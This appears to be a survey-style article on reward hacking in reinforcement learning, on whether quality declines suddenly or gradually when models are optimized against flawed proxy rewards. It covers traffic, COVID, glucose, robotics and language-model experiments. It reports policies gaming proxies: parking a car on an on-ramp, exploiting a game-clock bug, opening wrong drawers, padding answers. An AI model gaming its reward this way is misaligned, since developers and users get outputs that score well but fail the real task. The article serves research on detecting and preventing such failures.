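# Sudden versus gradual degradation when models are optimized against imperfect rewards

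## What is an imperfect reward, and when does a decline count as sudden?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers use it to improve language models at math, coding and conversation, to tune image generators toward pictures people like, and to train controllers for simulated robots and traffic. The score is almost always a stand-in for something harder to measure, and training can raise it while the model gets worse at its job. The model may worsen gradually over thousands of training steps, or seem to break between one check and the next. Telling these apart requires clear terms and a way to measure how fast the model declines.

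### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because, for any input, it defines a probability distribution over outputs or actions. For example, a language model learning to summarize news articles writes several summaries of the same article at each training step. Each summary is a rollout, a single sample from the policy. A scoring procedure gives every rollout a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring summaries more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The process repeats with new articles, and the model is never shown a correct summary.

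Many of the language models discussed here learn through GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method that the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO judges each rollout against the others in its group. If the rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, rollout $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and the update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage. Say the model writes four summaries, two plain ones that score 3 and two padded ones that score 7. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation 2, so the plain summaries get −1 and the padded ones +1. After the update the model pads a little more often.

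Only reward differences within a group of rollouts affect learning. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) shows that rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1 both give every rollout zero advantage, while 0, 1, 0, 1 gives the policy something to learn from. A policy that has narrowed until all its rollouts score alike has therefore lost the reward signal that could reverse the narrowing.

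### Proxy reward and true reward

The summarizer's score is a proxy reward, the number that training maximizes in place of what its developers want. The true reward is what they do want, presumably a short and accurate summary. In the example, padding already affects the two rewards differently.

For math and code, the proxy is often a program that checks the final answer or runs tests. For open-ended writing and images, it is often a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to predict which output people would choose. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that even a nearly perfect reward model is at best correlated with how useful the finished model is. Part of the problem is that one number has to represent many qualities. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of a flawed checker that gives a valid proof and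 a fabricated one the same score.

Developers measure the true reward only occasionally, using human raters, held-out tests or a second model as judge. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that these measures are imperfect too. A reported fall in true reward is therefore only as reliable as the measure used to detect it.

An error in the proxy isn't necessarily harmful. If the scorer adds the same bonus to every output, the ranking doesn't change and maximizing the score is safe. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes two kinds of error that do cause harm. Suppose a summarizer's outputs score 4 on average and the best possible summary scores 8. If a bad summary scores 9, maximizing the proxy can lead the policy to produce it instead of the best one. If a bad summary scores 6, the policy won't settle on it in the long run, but may stall near it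 for a while because it scores above the current average. This second error slows improvement but doesn't necessarily lower quality.

Reward hacking is a rise in the proxy reward that comes with a fall in the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal treatment. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

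$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the reward a policy earns on average. Their illustration is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Cleaning the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. Any training that moves the robot from the second policy to the first raises the score and leaves the house dirtier.

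Skalse and colleagues also prove that when the policy may mix actions at random in any proportion, almost every proxy is hackable. The only exceptions are proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, and cases where one of the two rewards is constant. Optimizing a hackable proxy could therefore lower the true reward, but the proof assumes nothing about the path that training takes from one policy to another, so the true reward might fall suddenly, fall gradually or not fall at all.

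Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider that definition too restrictive. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behavior of some base policy, and hacking as optimizing the proxy until the true reward falls below what the base policy achieved. Average vehicle speed, for instance, is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as cars are driven the way people normally drive. The two definitions can classify the same run differently. If quality starts at 50, climbs to 80 and then falls to 60 while the proxy score keeps rising, the fall from 80 to 60 is reward hacking under the proxy-up, true-down definition. It is not hacking under the second definition, because 60 is still above 50. The first definition is better for studying how fast quality declines, because it counts the fall from the peak.

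### Two measures of the policy: KL divergence and entropy

Developers usually log two numbers that describe the policy itself and carry no information about quality. KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. With $P$ for the current policy and $Q$ for the starting model,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

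Suppose the summarizer writes only plain or padded summaries, each 50% of the time at first. After some training, it pads 90% of the time. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, where zero means no change. The divergence would be the same if training had made 90% of the summaries plain, even though quality would have risen instead of fallen.

Many training recipes penalize KL divergence to keep the policy near its starting point. The penalty coefficient varies widely; it was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for the R1-Zero model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1-Zero's reference model was also replaced with the latest policy every 400 steps, which resets the measured divergence to zero each time even though the model keeps moving away from where it began. A KL value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which reference policy $Q$ it was measured against.

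Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are:

$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x) \log P(x)$$

The summarizer's entropy is 0.69 at 50/50, 0.33 at 90/10, 0.06 at 99/1, and zero if it always pads. In a real language model, the sum at each token runs over the whole vocabulary. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) spells out the figure usually reported, which averages those values over the tokens of a response and over many prompts. On an arithmetic problem with one right answer, low entropy may just mean that the model knows the answer, so it is not damage in itself.

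### Four kinds of visible damage

Mode collapse is the narrowing of a model's outputs to one or a few patterns. Verma describes a typical case in which per-token entropy falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05 and the rollouts in a group become identical. Artifacts are flaws that no competent output would contain. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. The text equivalent is a string of rare tokens that a reward model happens to score highly.

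Simplification leaves the output well formed but plainer. When Hong and colleagues rewarded an image model for objects that a detector could find, the model drifted toward simple scenes with the object in the middle. With loss of detail, the output keeps its subject and layout but has less fine content, such as texture and background in an image or specifics in a text. One example is the vague, hedging answers that Lambert lists among the common signs of excessive optimization.

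People often describe the first two as sudden and the last two as gradual. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), for example, describes entropy collapse as entropy that "drops rapidly" (RLVR is reinforcement learning in which a program verifies the answers). This pairing needs testing, and Hong and colleagues' runs only partly fit it. Their model trained on a human-preference score began to collapse shortly after step 1,200 of a planned 3,000 or so. But artifacts appeared under every reward they tried, including the detector reward, for which they report declining image quality but no comparable collapse.

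### A yardstick for speed

Reward hacking is typically drawn in one of two ways. Skalse and colleagues write that hacking "can occur suddenly" and describe a true reward that collapses while the proxy keeps climbing. In Lambert's sketch, quality peaks and then declines. Both are illustrations, and "sudden" has no agreed meaning in either.

A workable measure of a decline's speed is the number of training steps in which the middle 80% of it happens. This is the number of steps between the point where a tenth of the drop from peak to bottom has occurred and the point where nine tenths has. Leaving out the ends keeps a long flat tail from inflating the figure. As a rough convention, a decline is sudden if it takes less than a tenth of the run, provided quality was checked several times during the decline. If the decline falls between two neighboring checks, the data show only that it took less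 than one interval.

The second comparison is easy to neglect. Two invented runs of 2,000 steps both have a quality score of 80 up to step 1,000 and 40 from step 1,500 onward. Run A loses one point every 10 steps from step 1,050 to step 1,450. Run B drops from 80 to 40 in a single step, at step 1,250.

| Training step | Quality, run A | Quality, run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 | 80 |
| 1,100 | 75 | 80 |
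| 1,200 | 65 | 80 |
| 1,300 | 55 | 40 |
| 1,400 | 45 | 40 |
| 1,500 | 40 | 40 |

The middle 80% of run A's decline, from 76 to 44, takes 320 steps, or 16% of the run. Someone who checks every 10 steps gets more than 30 readings during that stretch and calls the decline gradual. But with a check every 500 steps, the only readings are 80, 80, 80, 40 and 40, so the same decline looks sudden, and run B produces the same five readings.

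When checks are frequent, noise can hide the change from one check to the next. If a model gets 80% right on a 100-question test, the standard error is 4 points, so a loss of one point per check is too small to detect between consecutive checks and becomes clear only over a dozen or more.

Published experiments vary a lot in how often they evaluate the model. *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which studies collapsing policies, evaluates every five steps, and other experiments evaluate every 20 or 50. Verma places the typical entropy collapse between steps 20 and 50. Evaluating every five steps would give about half a dozen readings during that collapse, while evaluating every 50 would probably give none.

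The ratio depends on the length of the run, which experimenters choose. Run A's 320 steps would be only 3% of a 10,000-step run, so the raw number of steps should always accompany the ratio. If experimenters stop a run before the decline ends, its lowest point is unknown. The ratio also differs from onset, which is the first step at which a decline or an exploit passes a stated threshold, such as half of all rollouts. A decline can be fast or slow whether its onset is early or late.

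### What is on the horizontal axis

The same decline can look steep or shallow depending on the horizontal axis. Lambert notes that the curve of rising score and falling quality appears with either KL divergence or training steps on that axis. The two curves have the same shape only if KL divergence grows at a constant rate during training, and it often doesn't. Suppose quality falls by 10 points for each unit of KL divergence. If KL divergence rises from 1 to 5 over 2,000 steps, quality gradually falls by 40 points. If large updates cause the same rise in 20 steps, the plot against steps shows a sudden drop, while the plot against KL divergence shows the same straight line as before. Whoever is supervising the second run still has only 20 steps to react.

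When quality is plotted against model size, each point is a separate model at the end of its own training. A jump between two sizes, as seen in some simulated control tasks, therefore doesn't show whether quality fell abruptly during any one run.

### When both rewards fall

Some runs that look like sudden reward hacking are training instability, in which the proxy and the true reward fall together. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports a case caused by rounding differences rather than an exploit. Large training systems generate rollouts with one piece of software and compute updates with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. In one run on math problems, a 30-billion-parameter model improved until step 280, after which its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its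 score on a separate validation exam fell from 0.293 to 0.067. A second run, identical except that the probabilities matched exactly, kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a validation score of 0.534.

Another experiment from the same paper shows that a single run can decline at two speeds. A smaller model was trained with GRPO and the same kind of mismatch. Its training reward fell from about 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped again after about step 1,610 and was near zero by about step 1,665. The researchers ran validation every 50 steps, so they could have measured the model once or twice at most during the second drop. TheRL training reward shows that drop in more detail because it is recorded for every batch of rollouts.

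Mode collapse counts as reward hacking when a model gives one answer to everything and keeps earning a high score for it, but as instability when the score falls along with quality. Verma accordingly lists entropy collapse separately from reward-driven failures. Telling hacking from instability requires plotting the proxy reward and an independent measure of quality over the same steps, because the outputs alone don't show which one occurred.

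## Does the decline come suddenly in simulated control tasks?

A simulator can compute the true reward of any policy at any point in training, without human raters or a second model as judge. Simulated control tasks, in which a policy drives cars, doses insulin or moves a robot, should therefore be the easiest place to see how fast quality falls. The best-known evidence for sudden falls comes from such tasks. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) found four cases in which the true reward dropped sharply, and introduced the term "phase transition" to this subject. But these drops appear across finished policies of different sizes, and the study provides much less evidence about what happens during a single training run.

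### Four simulators and nine flawed rewards

In the traffic simulator, the policy sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers. It observes only those cars and the ones directly ahead of and behind them. In the COVID simulator, the policy receives daily test results for a population modeled on Austin, Texas, and decides whether to raise, lower or keep the current level of social-distancing rules on a five-stage scale. Every five minutes, the glucose policy doses insulin for a simulated patient with Type 1 diabetes. The last environment is the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies.

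Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards for these tasks and sorted them by type of error. A misweighted proxy includes the right terms but gives them the wrong relative weights. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time. A proxy with a scope error measures the right quantity over too small an area. For each proxy, they trained networks of many sizes, with parameter counts spanning two to four orders of magnitude, and scored the resulting policies on both the proxy and the true reward.

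| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Does the true reward fall as models grow? | Is the drop sharp? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
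| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to a fall in true reward, and four of those falls were sharp. Three of the four sharp falls come from the same traffic simulator, so together the four are weaker evidence for a general pattern than if each had come from a different simulator.

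The highway merge task shows a sharp drop. The designers want short commutes but reward average speed. Smaller policies merge an autonomous car from the on-ramp, which slows highway traffic slightly, while larger policies stop the car on the ramp and never merge.

Some invented numbers show how keeping a car on the ramp can raise the average speed while lengthening the average commute. Suppose 20 cars are on a 600-meter stretch of highway and one car is on the ramp. If the car merges at 20 meters per second and the others slow from 30 to 25, the average speed is 24.8 and the average commute is about 24 seconds. If the car stays on the ramp, the others keep driving at 30, and the average speed is 28.6, including the stopped car. But after the car has waited five minutes, the average commute is 33 seconds, and it keeps growing as the car waits.

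In the COVID task, the proxy leaves out political cost, and larger policies tighten the rules earlier than smaller ones, before hospitals fill up. This keeps both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the proxy improves. Pan and colleagues count this earlier tightening as a loss because strict rules with few visible infections may cause unrest.

The glucose policies got worse without a sharp drop. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin, the larger model's treatment cost more overall. The true reward here is the cost to a patient who struggles to pay, so whether the higher cost counts as a decline depends on the patient. Laidlaw and colleagues later reversed these roles in a glucose task, making the patient's health the true reward and including the price of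 insulin in the proxy.

In Riverraid, penalizing shooting did no harm as models grew. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected more points. Some policies, however, earned a high proxy reward by using a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock runs.

### A jump between sizes is not a jump in time

Because each model size is trained separately, the large policy that parks the car may never have learned to merge. Or it may have merged early in training and then stopped merging, either gradually or within a few training steps. The plot against model size looks the same in all three cases.

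Suppose the share of rollouts in which the large policy stops the car rises from 0 to 100% during training, by one percentage point every 10 steps. If the true reward falls in proportion, the middle 80% of the decline takes 800 steps. Someone checking the run every 50 steps would notice the reward falling well before the decline was complete, but someone comparing only the finished large policy with a finished small one would see two completely different behaviors.

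The size results do suggest that a reward found safe on small networks may not be safe on larger ones, which may be able to carry out a strategy the small ones couldn't. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends isn't enough to catch every case of reward hacking.

Pan and colleagues also ran one test over training steps, in Riverraid. The true reward was for staying alive while moving smoothly, and the proxy gave smoothness too little weight. Both rewards rose at first, but with more training the proxy kept rising while the true reward fell, much like the rise and fall in Lambert's sketch. They don't list this among their phase transitions. The table above lists a Riverraid proxy with the same kind of flaw as harmless when model size varies, so a sweep over sizes can fail to show a decline that appears over time. This is one curve from one game, so it can't establish how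 declines usually proceed.

Two further experiments varied what the policy could do or see. When the traffic policy could choose its acceleration more finely, the true reward fell while the proxy stayed roughly constant. In the COVID simulator, more virus testing gave the policy better information but slightly lowered the true reward, again with little change in the proxy. These experiments also compare only finished policies, but they show that the true reward can fall without a noticeable rise in the proxy.

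### A good correlation gives little protection

Reward hacking occurred even when the proxy reward was positively correlated with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 rollouts at each of two checkpoints, one from the first 1% of training and the other with the highest proxy reward. In most cases it was clearly positive at both, though lower at the later one.

The exception was the highway merge with average speed as the proxy, where the correlation was negative, so the paper's main illustration isn't typical of its other cases. In Laidlaw and colleagues' version of the traffic task, the correlation was positive, but only for human-like driving, and people rarely stop indefinitely on an on-ramp. A correlation describes the sampled behavior, and training moves the policy away from that behavior.

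The resulting losses can be large. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, unrestrained training on the proxy lowered the true reward from −2,280 for the human-like policy to −57,380 in the traffic task, from −12.3 to −29.6 in the pandemic task, and from −72,600 to −599,000 in the glucose task. These are medians over five training runs, measured at the end of training, so they show how large the decline was but not how quickly it happened.

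### Detecting a bad policy without the true reward

Because the true reward may be unavailable outside a simulator, Pan and colleagues built a detection benchmark called Polynomaly. It contains 74 finished traffic and COVID policies of different sizes. One of the researchers labeled each policy acceptable or problematic based on its true reward, and the benchmark leaves out ambiguous cases. A detector must tell the two groups apart without access to the true reward, by comparing each policy with a single trusted one. The trusted policy is a small or medium-sized network whose behavior is acceptable. For the merge task with speed as the proxy, it has four hidden units.

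The baseline detectors run the suspect policy and, at regular intervals, compare its action distribution with the trusted policy's in the same situation. They measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, both of which are zero for identical distributions and grow as the overlap shrinks. Each detector uses either the mean or the range of these differences over the rollout as its alarm score.

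Pan and colleagues report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

| Task and flaw | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighted | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
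| Merge, speed for commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighted | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

No detector works on every task. The two averages do well on the bottleneck, where a highway narrows from four lanes to one, but are close to guessing on the merge task in which larger policies park the car. The range does best on COVID and poorly on the scope error. Someone without access to the true reward wouldn't know which detector to trust. The samples are also small. The COVID task has 6 problematic and 7 acceptable policies, or 42 pairs, so ranking one more pair correctly raises the AUROC by 2.4 points.

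Laidlaw and colleagues use glucose control to illustrate a more basic weakness of comparing actions. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy looks almost the same at each decision, but the small differences add up, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A detector that averages differences between actions could easily fail to flag this policy.

The benchmark tests whether a detector can classify finished policies, not how many steps before or after the onset of a decline it would detect the problem. Later researchers have mostly used the environments to compare remedies. For instance, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses them to test a method for correcting flawed rewards.

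### Curves from individual runs

Some older work in Atari games followed both rewards through training. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a reward predictor alongside the agent. Pan and colleagues recount one case in which an agent playing Pong learned to hit the ball back and forth instead of winning the point.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent against it for 50 million steps. Normally, their reward model keeps updating as an annotator compares short clips of the agent's play. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent ended up much worse than agents trained the normal way. The training curves show the predicted reward rising while the game score, in their word,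 "plummets."

This is a real fall within a run, and the description makes it sound fast. But Ibarz and colleagues plot only one training run per game, so the curves are weak evidence about how quickly such falls usually happen. When the reward model kept updating, they saw some temporary drops but no lasting reward hacking, because the annotator could mark down an exploit once it appeared often in the clips.

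Robotics work from 2025 and 2026 adds little evidence on this question. Researchers now often train robots on scores from models that watch video of the robot, and several compare those scores with true outcomes, but this work lacks a frequently sampled performance curve for a robot policy that was good and then got worse.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful measurements. The task is for a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward comes from Robometer, a model that scores camera images of the attempt but also gives high scores for opening the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues trained the policy for 40 iterations of 126 attempts each and tested it every 10 iterations on 512 fixed starting conditions. At the start, it succeeded 23.0% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 16.6% of the time. The changes below are averages over five runs.

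| Iteration | KL divergence per decision | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

The failure rate, averaged across runs, rises a little in every interval, with no jump. But averaging could hide jumps that came at different times in different runs, and a single run's failure rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, larger than most of the changes between checks. The data fit a gradual increase but don't rule out small jumps.

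Success also rises, so this isn't reward hacking if the true reward is simply the success rate. The true reward declines only if opening the wrong drawer does enough harm to outweigh the extra successes. From another starting policy, which Luo and colleagues had never trained on a learned reward, success rose by 10.2 points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Runs rewarded for actually opening the right drawer gained 13.9 points of success and only 1.6 points of wrong-drawer failures. On a physical robot arm, wrong-drawer failures also rose, from 8.3% of trials to 24.2%, after training on Robometer.

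Luo and colleagues explain why successes and wrong-drawer failures rise together by comparing scores. In the policy that started without learned rewards, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Gentle optimization makes any outcome that scores above the overall average more common, including both of these, while strong optimization makes the outcomes with the very highest scores displace the rest. In a restricted version of the task, where the policy only chooses among 24 fixed noise patterns that steer the robot, two GRPO runs gained 46 and 39 wrong-drawer failures out of 64 trials and lost 8 and 6 successes, though the smaller loss is within the margin of error. A long run might first increase both outcomes and then lose successes, which would look like a peak followed by a decline. Luo and colleagues saw these two effects in different setups, so this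 remains a guess.

In other recent experiments, success levels off or never rises. In *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso* (2025), which averages ten runs, success under one reward stopped improving after peaking at 30 million steps, while the reward kept rising. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm using a vision-language model's judgment of whether the arm had completed the task. The model often classified the task as complete too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the object. Over five runs, the predicted reward rose, but the arm never completed the task.

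Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *SOLE-R1* that robots trained on scores from GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro "quickly" find ways to look successful. Their robots start from random behavior. The driving policy in *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), which learned to stand nearly still under a simple collision penalty, may also have started that way. A policy that starts with almost no skill has almost no performance to lose, so these runs can show how soon an exploit appears but not how fast good performance breaks down.

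Some learned rewards don't fail during a training run. *GroundedDream* (2026) trains robot policies inside a learned video simulator and checks the rewards by replaying the policies' actions in a conventional simulator. At round 50, the rewards still matched the replay outcomes well, with a score of 86% averaged over the outcome classes, and mean task success had risen from 53.3% to 90.0%.

Frequent logging also isn't enough if the logs measure the wrong thing. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid over 13,500 iterations. After Bora removed a penalty on waist rotation, the waist stayed twisted at its 45-degree limit on every step. The logged reward was 27.4, against 25.7 for the corrected policy, and the robot fell less often, so the twisted policy looked better on every logged measure.

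In another stage, the robot lifted its foot to 61–69% of the target height according to the logs, but it didn't lift the foot at all without the random noise that training adds to actions. The noise had been tipping the foot onto its toe. Bora's remedy is to evaluate the policy without the noise and count foot height only when the foot carries almost no weight.

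## How does quality decline slowly in language models?

Experiments on language models, unlike most of those on the control tasks, trace how quality changes as optimization against one fixed proxy increases. In the best-known example, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that quality rises, peaks and then declines smoothly. Many people still picture reward hacking this way. Newer studies mostly find the same shape but add a lot of detail about what gets worse, and in at least one training log, a gradual decline ended in a collapse.

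### The overoptimization curve

Gao and colleagues needed more measurements than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as the true reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels, and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy. Because the gold model could score as many answers as they needed, they could track the true reward throughout optimization.

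They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model's parameters stay fixed. The model writes n answers to a question, and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the output. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters instead. For both methods, they plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and fitted a formula:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

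$R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting model. The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $a$ is how much the proxy helps at first and $b$ is how quickly its errors offset the gain.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at $d = a/2b$, with a gain of $a^2/4b$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b - b \ln d$, so the peak is at $d = \exp(a/b - 1)$, with a gain of $b$ times that distance. Past the peak, the gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

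The decline is slow in a hypothetical reinforcement learning run with $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$, and $d$ growing by 0.01 per training step. Steady growth is realistic because Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence rises roughly with the square of the number of steps when nothing penalizes it. The gain is 1.00 at step 100, peaks at 1.36 around step 272, and falls to 0.98 by step 500. It reaches zero at step 739 and −1.51 at step 1,000. The middle 80% of the decline takes about 490 steps, or 49% of the run, and the steepest single step accounts for 0.2% of the drop.

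With best-of-n, quality declines even more slowly when plotted against the number of samples, because the KL divergence, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, grows very slowly with $n$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, quality peaks at about 147 answers per question, and losing the whole gain would take about 24 million.

Neither formula contains a jump, but fitting a smooth formula to noisy data always produces a smooth curve. The best-of-n formula's success at prediction is better evidence of gradual decline. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it still fit when they tested it on up to 60,000.

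The smooth decline is also an average over many questions. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 30, the top answer was a sentence about stirring liquid, with a gold score of −0.15, and out of 100 it was a tornado, at −0.34. Out of 30,000 it was a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Quality on a single question can therefore drop abruptly, and averaging many such drops at different points produces the gradual curve.

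Gao and colleagues think quality declines mainly because optimization moves the answers outside the range the proxy learned from. If longer answers were better throughout the proxy's training data, it will keep rewarding length after length has stopped helping. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so quality eroded more slowly. The size of the language model mattered much less. Quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found sharp drops between model sizes in traffic control, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes and could easily have missed such a drop. Gao and colleagues also warn that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate the scorer deliberately, and that "phase changes" might break the trend in models that are.

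Later measurements support the general shape. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and measured how the peak depends on $M$, the number of human-style comparisons used to train the proxy. As $M$ went from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold increase, so adding comparisons raises the peak slowly. They only selected or reweighted sampled answers, so their study doesn't retest the reinforcement-learning curve.

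### Does quality have to have a single peak?

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) offer a theoretical reason for the shape in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They prove that, for best-of-n and similar selection methods, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once as selection gets stronger. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

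The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it does not hold for all of them. Suppose the only good answers are those between the 70th and 90th percentiles of the proxy score and those above the 99.9th. The chance that best-of-n returns a good answer then rises from 0.20 with one sample to 0.43 with 5, falls to 0.05 with 50, and rises again to 0.63 with 1,000. The proof wrongly applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with n.

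A narrower version does hold for best-of-n. Let $u$ be an answer's proxy percentile, from 0 to 1, and $r(u)$ the average true reward of answers at that percentile. Best-of-n returns percentile $u$ with density $n u^{n-1}$. Treating n as continuous and assuming $r$ is smooth, the average true reward $f(n)$ changes at the rate

$$f'(n) = \int_0^1 r'(u)\,(-\ln u)\,u^{n}\,du$$

This is a weighted average of the slopes of $r$, up to a positive factor, and the weights move toward the top percentiles as n grows. If true reward rises with the proxy score up to some point and falls beyond it, the average is positive at first and may later become negative, but it can't become positive again. So if $r$ changes direction at most once, $f$ does too. Developers usually don't know whether $r$ meets this condition, which depends on the particular proxy.

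The theorem also doesn't limit how sharp a turn can be. In best-of-n, the sampling itself smooths the decline somewhat. If every answer below the 99.9th percentile is perfect and every answer above it is worthless, quality drops abruptly at that percentile. But the chance of getting a perfect answer is $0.999^n$, which falls gradually from 90% at about 105 samples to 10% at about 2,300. This smoothing doesn't automatically carry over to reinforcement learning, where each update builds on the last.

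### What the model loses

A falling gold score doesn't show which qualities declined, but variety is usually one of them. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of training on human feedback, reports that models trained this way have low output entropy and concentrate on the most likely answers. They may also lose calibration, meaning that the probability a model assigns to an answer no longer matches how often such answers are right.

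Average accuracy can hide a loss of variety. If one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first and never the second, both average 50%. But with 64 attempts at each problem, the first model will almost certainly solve both, while the second will still solve only one.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter math model with GRPO. When they made more updates from each batch of rollouts, the model earned more reward in training, but its average accuracy on math tests improved by less than 1%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell, both in math and in other subjects.

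Answers also tend to get longer. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments, optimized models wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. In tests on direct alignment algorithms, correcting for length during training didn't fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse. The smaller models in those tests relied on length the most.

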